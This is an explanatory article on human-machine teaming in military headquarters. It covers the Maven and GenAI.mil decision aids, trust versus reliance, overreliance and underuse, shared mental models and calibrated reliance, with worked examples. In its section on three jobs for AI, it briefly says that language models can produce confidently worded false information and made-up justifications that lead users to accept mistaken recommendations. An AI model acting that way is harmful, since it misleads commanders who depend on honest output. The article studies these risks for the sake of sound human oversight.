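# Human-machine teaming in military command: shared mental models, trust and overreliance

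## Commanders, decision aids and the two ways reliance goes wrong

Human-machine teaming in military command means sharing the work of a headquarters between people and AI systems. The people are commanders, who have the authority to order forces into action, and their staffs of officers and analysts, who gather information, prepare plans and write orders. The AI systems are mostly decision-support systems, software that gives information or recommendations but leaves the decision to a person. Armed forces have used such software for decades, but the newer versions cover far more of the work and have far more users. In the US military alone, the number of users passed a million during 2026.

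Whether a decision aid helps depends a good deal on how people respond to its output. A staff can follow the aid when it is wrong or ignore it when it is right, and trying to prevent one of these errors can make the other more likely.

### What a commander and staff do

The staff works out where friendly and enemy forces are, what state they are in, and what the ground, the weather and the civilian population allow. Reports arrive late and contradict each other, and some come from an enemy who wants to mislead. The commander states an intent, a short account of the operation's purpose and of how things should stand when it ends. The staff uses this intent to develop several candidate plans, called courses of action, and compares them, often by playing each through against an officer who acts as the enemy. The commander then chooses one. Targets also need approval. Staff officers nominate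 an object or a person, check the identification, weigh the military value against the likely harm to civilians, and put the case to a commander with the authority to approve it.

An error early in this chain affects the later steps. A staff that has mistaken a fuel convoy for a missile battery will test its plans against a false picture of the enemy, and may later propose the wrong target. Staffs also rarely have enough time. CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, finds that commanders are most interested in AI at the operational level of war, between single battles and overall strategy, where a headquarters has to combine a lot of information quickly and lives depend on the result.

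### Three jobs for AI in a headquarters

One job of decision aids is to describe the situation by turning raw data into an account of what is where. The prominent example is the Maven Smart System, which the company Palantir develops and the US government owns. It grew out of a 2017 Pentagon project that trained software to pick out objects in drone footage. Maven now also takes in satellite imagery, maps and intelligence reports and combines them for commanders and analysts, as Terrill explains in *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (2026).

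Maven had about 50,000 users in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September, according to James Mazol, a senior Pentagon research official (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). The war with Iran, in which US forces used Maven to find targets, began between those two dates. In March the deputy defence secretary, Steve Feinberg, directed the services to make Maven a program of record, with a settled place in the defence budget, by the end of September. Terrill reports that about 5,500 Marines used the system in the month before a training summit in August. The Marine Corps opened it to all its commands on 1 October.

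Software can go further and recommend actions, ranking targets or proposing plans for a person to choose from. Maven is again the example, though the public record on this use is thinner. On 27 November 2026 Poland signed a contract worth about $300 million for five years' access to Maven. Weeks (2026), in *Poland Purchases Palantir's Maven Software*, reports that the system is to generate "possible action options" for the battlefield. Adamowski (2026), in *Poland picks Palantir's Maven to power military decision-making with AI*, also describes the purchase as support for military decisions. The contract is too recent to have produced any results.

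Language models draft text on request. GenAI.mil, a portal the Pentagon opened in December 2025, gives service members, civilian employees and contractors access to commercial models: Google's Gemini and, since August 2026, ChatGPT and Grok. *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'* (Harper, 2026) quotes Mazol's figures. Of the department's 3 million personnel, 1.7 million had used the portal by September, and about half a million seemed to use generative AI almost daily. At the start of 2025, roughly 80,000 people in the department used generative AI of any kind. A day later, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) reported a higher number from another official. The two figures are consistent only if the officials were counting different things.

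Much of this drafting is office work, as in *Pentagon officials boast of using AI to generate Congress reports* (Hale, 2026), but some of it is operational. The Marine Corps has replaced its manual process for filing situation reports with a Maven application, and commanders rely partly on those reports to understand what is happening. The Pentagon also intends to put the most capable commercial models on its secret and top-secret networks.

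The US Army is rebuilding the network that such software runs on. The four layers of Next Generation Command and Control, or NGC2, are transport, which carries the data; infrastructure, which supplies the computing; the data; and the applications that soldiers see. Two divisions experimented with it for more than a year. Lawrence reports in *III Armored Corps receiving baseline NGC2 capabilities* (2026) that III Armored Corps is getting only transport and infrastructure for now, while I Corps, which faces the Pacific, is due to get all four layers. Ceder reports in *US Army taps 9 companies to build next-gen command and control software* (2026) that software deliveries to I Corps were under way in October, when the Army also hired nine companies to write applications for $93.6 million. The commander of I Corps, Lieutenant General Matt McFarlane, wants NGC2 throughout the corps by the end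 of fiscal 2027. Ceder reports in *Timing to roll out US Army's NGC2 depends on funds, commander says* (2026) that McFarlane told reporters the pace depends on resources, and that Congress had not yet approved the Army's request for $904 million. NGC2 is therefore much less widely deployed today than Maven or GenAI.mil.

Both Maven and NGC2 bring many sources together in one place. *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (Croxton, 2026) quotes the Pentagon's AI chief crediting Maven with replacing "six, eight, ten" older data-analysis systems. This saves staff from reconciling separate screens, but it may also leave them with fewer independent ways to check the combined picture.

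The outputs of the three jobs differ in how easy they are to check. An analyst who doubts that a shape in an image is a launcher can look at the image again or send another drone. A proposed plan can't be checked this way, because it depends on a forecast of what people will do. CSET distinguishes predictions based on physical laws from predictions about human interactions, which lack accurate models and directly observed data, and it treats what the enemy will do as a question no system can fully settle. Language models used for drafting can produce confidently worded false information and made-up justifications for it, and they can make a user more likely to accept a mistaken recommendation.

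### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

People deal with any complicated device through a mental model, a simplified understanding of how it works that they use to explain it and predict what it will do. A driver's mental model of a car can leave out fuel injection and still be good enough for driving. Mental models of AI systems are harder to get right, because habits of judgement that work well with people can mislead. An officer who sees a colleague do something very difficult will assume that the colleague can also do something easy. *Stop Using AI. Start Commanding It* (Nichols, 2026) cites a counterexample from the test results of METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview solved a 30-hour robotics task in all six attempts, but failed twice on a ten-second task that a model three years older had solved.

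Trust is an attitude, the expectation that a person or system will help when one is uncertain and vulnerable. Reliance is the behaviour of acting on a system's output or leaving a task to it. Trustworthiness is how dependably a system does a given task under given conditions, so it can fall when the conditions change, even if the software stays the same. An image classifier trained on desert scenes, for example, may do badly in a northern forest. CSET warns that AI systems tend to fail in settings that differ in important ways from their training data.

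Trust and reliance usually move together, but not always. An officer may distrust a machine-made target list but use it anyway because the deadline leaves no time to make another. A second officer may trust the same list and still verify every entry because the unit's procedure requires it. Researchers who inferred trust from behavior alone would conclude that the first officer trusted the list more, while a questionnaire would show the opposite.

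Institutions can also separate reliance from trust. A service can instruct its people to use a system, and the Pentagon has encouraged them with posters, but no service can instruct its people to expect the system to help. The user counts for Maven and GenAI.mil are therefore weak evidence of either reliance or trust. They show that people opened the software, but not how often someone acted on an output or whether the output was correct.

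### The four outcomes of advice

Suppose a system labels a vehicle as a missile launcher. The label can be right or wrong, and an officer can accept or reject it.

| | The person follows the advice | The person rejects the advice |
|---|---|---|
| **The advice is right** | Sound reliance: the staff identifies the launcher | Underuse: the staff dismisses a real launcher |
| **The advice is wrong** | Overreliance: the staff treats a lorry as a launcher | Sound rejection: the staff catches the mistake |

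Two of the four outcomes are errors. Underuse means ignoring or rejecting a system when it is right, and overreliance means following it, or leaving it unwatched, when it is wrong. Automation bias, the psychological tendency to let an automated output replace one's own checking, can lead to overreliance. Algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject advice because it comes from a machine, can lead to underuse. An error alone does not prove that the person had either tendency. An officer who follows a system that is right 95 times in 100 will sometimes follow it into a mistake, and may still have judged well given the information available at the time.

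The aim is calibrated reliance, which rises and falls with how likely the system is to be right in the case at hand. In an invented example, a system is right in 80 cases out of 100. A staff that always follows it relies on it soundly 80 times and overrelies 20 times. A second staff, told that the system is 80 per cent accurate, follows it in 80 per cent of cases, chosen at random. On average it follows 64 pieces of right advice and rejects 4 pieces of wrong advice, which makes 68 sound outcomes, fewer than the first staff's 80. A third staff can tell good advice from bad, so it follows the 80 right answers and rejects the 20 wrong ones, yet its acceptance rate is the same as the second staff's. Readers can therefore learn little from how often soldiers accept a system's advice unless they also know how often the advice was right and which pieces of it the soldiers accepted.

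The two errors are seldom equally harmful. Let *p* be the probability that the advice is right, *W* the harm from following it if it is wrong, and *R* the harm from rejecting it if it is right. The expected harm is (1 − *p*)*W* from following the advice and *pR* from rejecting it, so following is the better choice when *p* is greater than *W*/(*W* + *R*). If striking the wrong vehicle is nine times as bad as letting a launcher go, the officer should want better than 90 per cent confidence before accepting the label. If a missed launcher means a missile on a crowded base, the threshold drops. How far the officer should rely on the system can therefore change from day to day within an operation, even when its accuracy stays the same. In practice the hard part is estimating *p*, which the officer has to do from a mental model of the system and any other available evidence.

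Overreliance takes two forms. In an error of commission, a person acts on a wrong output, as when the lorry is treated as a target. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because no alert came. For example, an operator whose software is supposed to signal movement along a road may stop watching the road, so a column that the software misses passes unseen. Omissions are harder to study because a log of accepted and rejected recommendations does not record them. They also have many causes in war. Sensors do not cover everything, and an enemy who learns what the software detects has strong reason to disguise its forces.

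### Mission command

Western armed forces already have a doctrine for relying on others under uncertainty. In mission command, commanders state their intent and let subordinates choose how to carry it out. The US Army's command and control manual, *ADP 6-0*, illustrates the idea with the Prussian field marshal Helmuth von Moltke and with Ulysses Grant's 1864 orders to William Sherman, in which Grant told Sherman to break up an enemy army but left the plan of campaign to him. Such orders work only if the superior can anticipate how the subordinate will use this freedom, and if the subordinate understands the purpose well enough to depart from the plan when it fails. The US Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 1-1, Mission Command* therefore bases mission command on trust, shared awareness and an understanding of the commander's intent. *ADP 6-0* requires "an environment of mutual trust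 and shared understanding", as quoted in *Mission Command's Asymmetric Advantage Through AI-Driven Data Management*. War Room, the US Army War College's online journal, lists the Army's seven principles of mission command as competence, mutual trust, shared understanding, commander's intent, mission orders, disciplined initiative and risk acceptance.

These words describe relations between people, and how far they apply to software is an open question. Nichols would apply them broadly, and wants commanders to treat AI agents as subordinates who receive intent and qualify on real missions. But he concedes that a person who takes up a post under orders becomes answerable for it, unlike an agent, so the commander has to own every authority and every risk.

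There are three competing views of how AI should fit into this kind of command. Advocates of teaming want people and machines to have a shared mental model, meaning compatible knowledge of the task, the equipment and each other, and expect this to produce predictability and cohesion. Others see AI as a tool and want to improve people's ability to judge when to follow its output. A more sceptical group worries that software narrows a commander's judgement earlier, by selecting the information and options the commander sees before there is any advice to accept or reject.

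## The case for making AI a teammate with a shared mental model

Members of a good crew often help each other before anyone asks. A navigator gives the new heading just as the pilot needs it, and a signaller holds back a routine message while the commander is busy. Many psychologists attribute this to a shared mental model, the compatible knowledge that crew members hold. Advocates of teaming reason that if such knowledge makes human teams quick and dependable, an AI system that does part of a headquarters' work needs some version of it too, and the people who work with the system need matching knowledge of how it works.

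### Navy research and the Vincennes

Janis Cannon-Bowers, Eduardo Salas and Sharolyn Converse set out the theory in a book chapter in 1993. Cannon-Bowers and Salas worked at the US Navy's training laboratory in Orlando, and the chapter appeared five years after the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. The shootdown brought money to their field. In The Human Behavior Podcast's *Why High-Functioning Teams Fail*, Joan Johnston, a psychologist whom the Navy hired to work on the problem, recalls that a congressional investigation led to a six-year research programme, Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS), with Cannon-Bowers and Salas as its architects. Johnston and Paris, writing from the same laboratory, trace the programme both to the Vincennes and to the USS Stark, a frigate whose crew made the opposite error in 1987 by failing to stop an Iraqi aircraft from hitting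 it with missiles.

The ideas are older than the TADMUS programme. Cannon-Bowers, Salas and Jeffrey Grossman described the programme in a paper that Collyer (1992) printed in *The 27th International Applied Military Psychology Symposium*. They list shared mental models among several emerging lines of research that TADMUS would draw on, and they credit a 1987 study with one of the theory's main distinctions, between taskwork and teamwork. In *The Role of Shared Mental Models in Developing Team Situational Awareness*, Stout, Cannon-Bowers and Salas go back as far as a 1952 study of B-29 bomber crews, which found that men who knew more about each other's duties tended to belong to crews that raters judged more effective.

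Cannon-Bowers and Salas were writing about shared models by 1990, after the shootdown, so the disaster may have shaped how they framed the theory. More clearly, it gave researchers funding, a problem to solve and naval crews to study. Paris, Salas and Cannon-Bowers (2000) write in *Teamwork in multi-person systems* that visible failures have often driven research on teams, and they call the shared mental model the hallmark of their field in the 1990s.

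### What team members share

The Navy researchers were thinking of a warship's combat information centre, where operators at consoles detect and identify aircraft and one person decides whether to fire. According to the 1993 chapter, each member of such a team has up to four mental models, which Andrews and colleagues (2022) summarise in *The role of shared mental models in human-AI teams*.

The equipment model covers how the radar and consoles work. The task model covers what the team has to do, the procedures for doing it and the likely results. The team interaction model covers who does which job, who needs which information, and how and when members talk. The teammate model covers each member's skills, habits and preferences. For example, an operator who knows that a colleague is especially competent may adjust their own work accordingly.

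Knowledge of the equipment and task is part of taskwork, the skills of doing the job, while knowledge of roles and teammates is part of teamwork, the skills of working together. The 1987 study found that taskwork and teamwork develop separately as a team trains, so a crew of expert operators can still be a poor team.

*Reflections on shared cognition* (Cannon-Bowers and Salas, 2001) still listed what must be shared, and what "shared" means, among the open questions. Team members have similar models if they would answer the same questions in the same way, and their models are accurate if those answers are also right. Andrews and colleagues quote the psychologist Nancy Cooke's point that "all team members could have similar knowledge and they could all be wrong". For example, two operators who both mistake a certain radar track for a fighter will predict each other well, but both will be wrong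 about the track. Similarity is enough only when any convention will do, such as which side of a corridor to walk on.

Complementary models differ in content but fit together. Stout and colleagues give the example of a fighter's pilot and the officer who runs its radar. The pilot doesn't need to know in detail how the radar works, but does need to know when the radar scope lacks some piece of flight information, so as to supply it. They therefore insist that compatibility matters more than overlap. The specialists in a headquarters, such as an intelligence officer and a logistics officer, can't all know the same things, but each can learn what the others need and when. One of Cooke's measures tests this by asking team members about knowledge that belongs to other people's roles. In a 1998 study, she found that teams' scores on this measure often improved with time, and that their performance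 rose with their scores.

### How compatible knowledge speeds a team up

Stout and colleagues divide a team's shared knowledge into declarative, procedural and strategic knowledge. Declarative knowledge consists of facts, such as who holds which post. Procedural knowledge covers the order and timing of steps. Strategic knowledge is knowing what to do when the plan fails or information is missing, including which signs call for which response and who on the team can help. They consider strategic knowledge the most important when conditions change quickly, because the facts and procedures do not change with them.

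In a hypothetical case, an operator on a warship sees an unknown aircraft turn towards the ship. The operator and the deciding officer both take the turn as a reason to look more closely. The operator knows the officer will want the aircraft's altitude and whether it is climbing or descending, and reports both. The officer expected this report and has kept the voice circuit clear. A third team member knows the officer would next order a radio warning to the aircraft, and has already begun to give it. All three have interpreted the turn in compatible ways, predicted what the others need, and acted as the others expected.

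Volunteering information mainly saves time. If each message takes three seconds, ten facts take a minute when the officer has to ask for each one and half a minute when the operator volunteers them. Johnston says a crew may have less than a minute to respond to an air threat. The circuits are also crowded. Operators wear headsets with different channels in each ear, and when Johnston tried listening to the traffic on a real ship, she could stand it for only five or ten minutes.

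Team members have to build this knowledge when they have time to talk through plans and roles, so that they can draw on it when they are busy. The TADMUS researchers proposed teaching people about each other's posts, having them practise each other's tasks, and giving them guided practice with feedback. They also wanted team leaders to state their own view of the task and what they expected of each member. The training has to continue because this knowledge fades without use.

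Early studies give the mechanism some support. In one, the more effective tactical teams were more likely to offer information before it was requested. In a 1987 command simulation, pairs under heavy load passed resources to each other unprompted. A later flight simulation, which Stout and colleagues also review, found that pairs who knew more about each other's jobs coordinated better and volunteered more information, though they did not talk significantly more or less than other pairs. That last result fits poorly with the claim that good teams talk less, as do older studies cited in the TADMUS paper, which found that better aircrews talked more. The safer claim is that good teams volunteer a larger share of what they say. An early attempt to give student teams shared models produced no gain, although Stout and colleagues doubt that it gave them much shared knowledge.

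The theory also suits some parts of a headquarters better than others. DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus (2010) place military and surgical teams at one end of a range, where people depend closely on each other and have little time, and software designers and management consultants at the other. An air-defence cell belongs with the surgical teams, while a planning staff with two days to compare courses of action is closer to the consultants and has time to ask questions.

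### When one member is a machine

The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a report by an expert committee in the United States, argues for applying this research to AI. An AI system can take on a role in a task, act with some independence, and depend on people as they depend on it. A soldier may depend on a map or a helmet, but neither has a role of its own. The committee also argues that the need for coordination grows as a technology becomes more capable. It prefers to compare AI systems to working animals, which have long served in military teams, and doesn't regard the systems as human or as anyone's equal. It notes wide agreement that a person should be in charge. The committee considered the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman's objection that the word "teammate" misleads users, but kept the word.

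Andrews and colleagues describe what a shared mental model would require in the simplest mixed team, one person and one AI system. Each needs a model of the task and a model of the other. The entries below are examples from air defence.

| | Model of the task | Model of the other member |
|---|---|---|
| **The person** | What counts as a threat, and when the rules allow fire | What the system checks, how it reports, and where it tends to fail |
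| **The AI system** | Track data and the criteria for a threat | What the person is responsible for, has already seen, and has time to do |

Prior knowledge, the task, the other member, and the designer all shape each model. The designer trains the person and may determine nearly everything about the system. As the person and the system work together and resolve disagreements, their models should come to produce the same expectations. Andrews and colleagues define the shared mental model as the parts of the two models that produce the same expectations, so it is a relation between the members.

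The machine's half of the shared mental model is usually incomplete. Almost any working system has something that can count as a model of the task, because it has to represent the part of the world it deals with, but a system built for one task generally makes no inferences about the people who use it. The National Academies committee describes the result in a study of crews controlling a remotely piloted aircraft. An artificial teammate could exchange messages in restricted English but did not anticipate what its human teammates needed to know. They had to ask, which made the crew slower to process targets.

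Much of a machine's behaviour is also fixed. Two officers who expect different things of each other can both adjust, but if a system always lists aircraft by distance, the officer has to learn that it does. Andrews and colleagues point out that similarity between mental models is no longer the right test for behaviour of this kind. There is only one correct expectation, so the test is whether the person has it.

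People learn about a colleague from years of conversation, tone of voice and shared work, but they learn about a system mainly through its interface, so a poor display limits how good their mental model can become. Some systems are simple enough for a user to follow directly. Others need a separate explanation after the event, which may persuade the user without being accurate. Language models can answer questions about their work in ordinary words, but a fluent answer may still be a poor guide to what the model will do next.

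The officer's model of the system and the system's model of the officer can both go out of date. A software update can change what the system checks, and a different officer can take over at a shift change. Martin Tolcott, a decision researcher whose paper appears in Collyer's collection, saw part of this problem in the early 1990s. He wanted any decision aid that learns or adapts to warn its users whenever its logic changes. "A decision aid that is not well understood will not be used," he wrote. Larger teams have more models to keep current, because every pair of members who share responsibilities needs them. A team of six can contain 15 such pairs.

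### Building the machine's model of people

Scheutz, DeLoach and Adams published a detailed design for the machine's side of a shared mental model in 2017. It would give robots a store of facts about the task and the team, and logical rules for working out what each teammate knows, believes and intends. Psychologists call this ability theory of mind. For example, if a new track appears on an operator's screen while the operator is watching, the system infers that the operator knows about it and does not need to report it again. The system would also estimate how hard people are working, using signals such as heart rate, to forecast who will need help. Robots can share information directly through common memory, which people cannot do.

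The 2017 paper was a proposal. In 2020, Gervits and colleagues built a version and tested it in a simulated task where people worked with several robots. They reported the first experimental support for the idea in human-machine teams. However, the robots shared knowledge only with each other, and nobody measured what the people believed. Andrews and colleagues regard this as the main gap in both projects, because a robot's model of its human partner can be detailed but wrong.

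Engineers can also model people with inverse reinforcement learning, which infers the goal that best explains a person's actions. A system could then use that goal to predict what the person will do next. The method requires many recorded demonstrations, and researchers have tested it mostly on well-defined, formal problems. Other programs estimate workload from how well someone performs a small side task, such as pressing a button at intervals. Rule-based designs are easier to inspect, but the older ones broke easily and did not scale. As of 2022, according to Andrews and colleagues, nobody had shown by measurement that any version of a shared model between people and AI improved team performance.

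### Observability, predictability and directability

A second line of work starts from the machine's outward behaviour instead of its inner model of people. In 2004 Gary Klein and colleagues listed ten challenges for making automation a "team player". They wanted team members to be able to predict and direct each other, and to make their status and intentions obvious. In 2014 Matthew Johnson and colleagues turned these ideas into a design method called coactive design.

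A system is observable if it shows the relevant parts of its state, including what it is doing and what it has not done, in a form people can interpret. It is predictable if its behaviour is regular enough for others to plan around. It is directable if people can change what it does while it works. These requirements apply in both directions, so the system must also follow what the people are doing and be able to influence them, for instance with a warning. Designers go through the job step by step, asking who performs each step, who could help, and what each party would need to see, predict or change to do so. The answers become requirements for the software and the display.

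These properties give the person what they need to form an accurate mental model. They also connect teaming to human control. According to the National Academies committee, a NATO working group concluded that people have meaningful control of an AI system only if they can predict and affect its behaviour, are free to choose, have enough time, and understand the situation.

Predictability is different from accuracy. An image classifier that fails only in fog may be easier to work with than a slightly more accurate one that fails at random, because the officer knows when to send a drone to check. Predictability can also conflict with the wish for a system that adapts to its users, because a machine that adjusts its behavior to fit its model of a user may become harder for that user to predict. Engineers have tried for decades to build automation that takes over work when people are overloaded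 and hands it back later, with mixed results, partly because the changes could disrupt the people they were meant to help. According to Andrews and colleagues, researchers broadly agreed that such systems should change the division of work sparingly and show clearly when they do, and that users should be trained for these changes.

### Cohesion and commander's intent

Cohesion, the bonds that hold a team to its task and its members to one another, appeals to armed forces. At the 1991 symposium that Collyer describes, an Italian naval psychiatrist reported that morale, cohesion and similar factors accompanied improving performance aboard small ships, though he warned that the sample and methods might not support a general conclusion. But Paris and colleagues class cohesion as a team attitude, along with mutual trust, and shared models of the task as team cognition. Proponents of teaming therefore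 need to explain how one leads to the other.

They argue that a member who keeps predicting a teammate's behavior correctly has a reason to trust that teammate. Trust makes people more willing to accept what the teammate tells them, which keeps their models up to date, and more willing to commit to a joint task. Hanna and Richards (2018), whose study Andrews and colleagues review, found correlations consistent with this in teams of people and animated virtual characters. People who reported more shared understanding also reported more trust in the character. Trust was correlated with commitment to the task, and commitment with better team performance. Participants rated their own shared understanding, however, so people who already liked the character may have felt that they understood it.

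Commitment is harder to define for a machine. One definition comes from joint intention theory, a 1991 account of teamwork, which requires members to pursue the common goal and to tell each other about important events. These would include learning that the goal cannot be reached. Engineers can build that behaviour into software without assuming that the software cares about anyone. The bonds in a mixed team would then be the people's attachment to the task and to each other, their willingness to keep working with the system, and the system's reliable reporting of important events.

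Proponents can connect this to mission command because commander's intent, like a shared mental model, lets people act sensibly when they can't stop to talk. Stout and colleagues describe a study of flight crews in which the captains of the better crews planned more, and their plans gave the whole crew a shared context for later messages. The National Academies committee likewise wants each member's goals to be compatible with the team's overall goal, though it concedes that the meaning of "goal alignment" is unclear. Nichols applies the same thinking to software by proposing to give AI agents intent as well as tasks.

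A planning task shows why the shared mental model should include the commander's purpose. Suppose a commander wants to stop an enemy from crossing a river this week and to use the bridge there next week. A planning system given only the first aim may recommend destroying the bridge. If the system is also given the second, it can rule this out or report that it can find no other way to stop the crossing. The staff can also better predict which plans the system will offer.

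### A disagreement about who does what

A person and a system can share a purpose and a task and still fail as a team. Suppose an AI system watches the airspace around a base and lists aircraft whose speed, height and heading suggest an attack. An air-defence officer decides whether to fire. The officer and the system use the same criteria, and protecting civilian aircraft is part of the task for both. The officer believes the system checks each aircraft against airline schedules and transponder codes and marks the civilian ones. But the designers left that check to the officer, who has a separate display for it.

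An aircraft appears on the list without a mark. The officer assumes the missing mark means that the system checked and found no airliner, but the system made no check. Suppose that of every 100 listed aircraft, 30 are civilian and 70 are hostile. If the system had screened them and marked 27 of the 30 civilian aircraft, only 3 of the 73 unmarked aircraft would be civilian, and the chance that an unmarked aircraft was hostile would be about 96 per cent. Without screening, the chance is 70 per cent. An officer who wanted better than 90 per cent confidence before firing would therefore fire because of the mistaken assumption, when the correct figure would have led them to wait.

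A test of task knowledge would miss this fault, because the officer's answers would be correct and match the system's criteria. The fault lies in the team interaction model, and asking the officer who checks for airliners would expose it. Training could correct the officer's belief, as could a more observable system, with a field on each track that reads "civilian check not done". A directable system would let the officer order the check from the same screen. If the system also had a model of the officer, it could detect that the airline display was still closed and prompt the officer before any decision to fire, but this would add another alert in a busy room.

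An officer who discovers the misunderstanding after a near miss may stop trusting the system altogether and start rechecking its speeds and headings, which were never in doubt. Overreliance on one function would then have led to underuse of the others. With an accurate mental model of the system, the officer could keep relying on it for tracking while doing the civilian check by hand.

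## The case for treating AI as a tool and calibrating reliance on it

The air-defence officer in that example needed to know that the system did not check for airliners and that three in ten of the aircraft it listed were civilian. A good manual could have supplied both facts, and neither requires thinking of the system as a teammate. Many engineering psychologists start from cases like this. They treat automation as equipment, ask when people should use it, and count both overreliance and underuse as errors. In their view, neither increasing nor decreasing soldiers' trust in AI is a sensible goal in itself.

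### Misuse, disuse and abuse

Parasuraman and Riley supplied much of the vocabulary in *Humans and Automation* (1997), where they call overreliance "misuse" and underuse "disuse". They link misuse to workload, the automation's reliability and consistency, and how clearly it displays its state. They find that disuse is commonly caused by false alarms.

An alarm that does well in tests can still produce many false alarms if its designers overlook how rare the danger is. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 aircraft are hostile, and that an alarm sounds for all 10 and for 5 per cent of the other 990. The crew hears about 50 false alarms and 10 real ones, and may well start to ignore them. The designers can make the alarm less sensitive, but it will then miss some hostile aircraft, and a crew that relies on it may miss them too.

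Civilian industry has seen both overreliance and underreliance on automation. Lee and See, in *Trust in automation* (2004), describe the cruise ship Royal Majesty, which drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground after its automated navigation system malfunctioned and the crew failed to intervene. In some paper mills, by contrast, operators rejected automated controllers that could have helped them. The US Army took an early interest in both problems, and Dzindolet, Dawe and colleagues examined them for its research laboratory in *A Framework of Automation Use* (2001).

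Parasuraman and Riley also use the term "abuse" for cases where designers or managers automate a function without due regard for the people who will work with it, so that operators are left with whatever tasks weren't automated. Abuse can cause both misuse and disuse. Headquarters staff who are given a target-ranking tool but no time to check its entries may overrely on it, even if they understand its limits well.

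Misplaced trust in a machine can begin far from its operator. In *Miscalibration of Trust in Human Machine Teaming*, Christianson, Cooke and Herdt (2023) use the Boeing 737 Max as a warning to armed forces, although they note that its software was not true AI. Boeing moved the engines, which changed how the aircraft flew, and used software to make it handle like an older 737. This spared the company the cost of presenting it as a new aircraft and retraining pilots. On two flights, a faulty sensor reading made the software put the aircraft into repeated dives, and everyone on board died. Most of the misplaced trust came from outside the cockpit, since Boeing had trusted the software and the regulator had trusted Boeing's certification of it.

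### What trust rests on

Lee and See argue that trust guides people's decisions about whether to rely on a machine when it is too complex to understand fully and no procedure covers the situation. Trust therefore matters less in an organisation that runs on fixed procedures than in one that replaces them with expectations about what others can do, as mission command does.

In their account, beliefs about a system shape trust in it, trust shapes the intention to use it, and the intention leads to action if circumstances allow. Workload, lack of time and confidence in one's own skill can all intervene, which is one reason reliance does not always match trust.

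Trust can rest on information about a system's performance, process or purpose. Performance is what the system does, including its record so far. Process is how it works and whether its methods suit the situation. Purpose is why the designers built it and whether people are using it as intended.

A military staff might have a year of good results from desert exercises with a system that ranks vehicles as targets. Those results are evidence about the system's performance. If the staff also know that it depends heavily on engine heat, which is a fact about process, they can expect trouble from an enemy who sets out heated decoys, even before the record shows any failures. If they know that the designers meant it to rank only military value, they won't read a high rank as a finding that no civilians are nearby.

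Trust based only on a machine's past performance is fragile, because after a surprising failure people cannot tell whether it was a one-off or a sign of worse to come. Lee and See draw here on studies of human relationships, which found that trust based on understanding someone's motives survives better than trust based only on reliable behaviour. Knowledge of a machine's process and purpose is part of a good mental model, so advocates of teaming want people to have it too. Unlike teaming, the tool view does not require the machine to have a model of the person.

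Lee and See use "calibration" for the match between a person's trust and what the system can do. They add two further requirements, resolution and specificity. Resolution is how far trust changes when capability changes. An officer's trust has poor resolution if it is almost as high for a system that is right 60 per cent of the time as for one that is right 95 per cent of the time. Specificity means attaching trust to particular functions and moments, as when an officer trusts a system's tracking but not its identification, and trusts the tracking less in heavy rain. Officers need all three to adjust their reliance to each case.

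A person's general attitude to machines may be a poor guide to how well they calibrate their reliance on them. Lee and See cite a 1993 experiment by Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman, who had measured how complacent people tended to be about automation. When the automation's reliability stayed constant, the more complacent people detected 53.4 per cent of its failures and the less complacent only 18.7 per cent. Lee and See suggest, as an idea for further research, that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust. A single unexpected result is weak evidence, but it does count against choosing sceptics for a job on the assumption that they will catch more errors.

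### The arithmetic of siding with the aid

Suppose an officer and an aid each judge which of 100 vehicles are missile launchers. The aid is right in 90 cases and the officer, working alone, in 80.

| | Officer right | Officer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Aid right** | 74 | 16 |
| **Aid wrong** | 6 | 4 |

The officer sees the aid's answer and makes the final decision. When the two agree, the officer has no reason to change the answer, so the pair gets 74 cases right and 4 wrong. The remaining 22 cases are disagreements. Let *x* be the share of the 16 cases in which the officer sides with the aid when only the aid is right, and *y* the share of the 6 in which the officer does so when the aid is wrong. The pair's score is then

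74 + 16*x* + 6(1 − *y*) = 80 + 16*x* − 6*y*.

With *x* = 0.6 and *y* = 0.2, the pair scores 88.4. That is over eight cases more than the officer would get alone, but the aid alone would have scored 90. If *x* rises to 0.8 and *y* stays at 0.2, the pair scores 91.6, which is higher than either would score alone. At that value of *y*, the pair matches the aid's score when *x* = 0.7.

In the better case, the officer sides with the aid in 14 of the 22 disagreements. The pair would score only 86.4 if the officer chose which 14 at random, but 94 if all 14 were among the 16 cases where the aid was right.

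An officer who can't tell good advice from bad has equal values of *x* and *y*, so the score is 80 + 10*x*. The score rises as the officer trusts the aid more, but only to 90, when the officer always follows it. The officer and aid can score above 90, up to a ceiling of 96, only if the officer can tell good advice from bad, so this ability matters more than the overall level of trust. It depends on having some clue to when the aid fails, such as fog, an unfamiliar type of vehicle, or a report that the aid did not receive. Experiments are needed to test whether displays, explanations and training can supply such clues.

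How the officer should handle a disagreement with the aid depends on whether one kind of error does more harm than the other. When the officer and the aid disagree, the aid is right in 16 cases out of 22, or 73 per cent. When they agree, they are right in 74 out of 78, or 95 per cent. If these rates also hold for vehicles that the aid labels as launchers, and the commander requires more than 90 per cent confidence before a strike, the officer should strike only when both agree, even though the aid is usually right when they differ. Some launchers would escape under this rule, and the commander accepts that by setting such a high threshold.

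A commander whose officer and AI score 88.4 together faces an awkward choice, because the AI would score higher alone. Ryseff (2024), in *Mastering Human-Machine Warfighting Teams*, warns that the Pentagon may have to choose between letting AI act without human oversight and giving up an advantage to less scrupulous enemies. Part of his answer is to build aids that are good at what people are bad at. Suppose soldiers find 80 of 100 roadside bombs. A detector that finds 75 of the same 80 adds nothing, but one that finds only 12 of the 20 they miss raises the total to 92. False alarms would reduce the gain, but someone who tested each detector alone would still choose the less useful one.

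### Objections to the word "teammate"

Calling a system a teammate may make it harder for people to use it correctly. In *Can computers be teammates?* (Nass, Fogg and Moon, 1996), the Stanford researcher Clifford Nass and his colleagues examined whether people would form a team relationship with a computer. They told some of their 56 participants that they and the machine depended on each other. In many studies, Nass's group found that people respond socially to computers with human-like designs.

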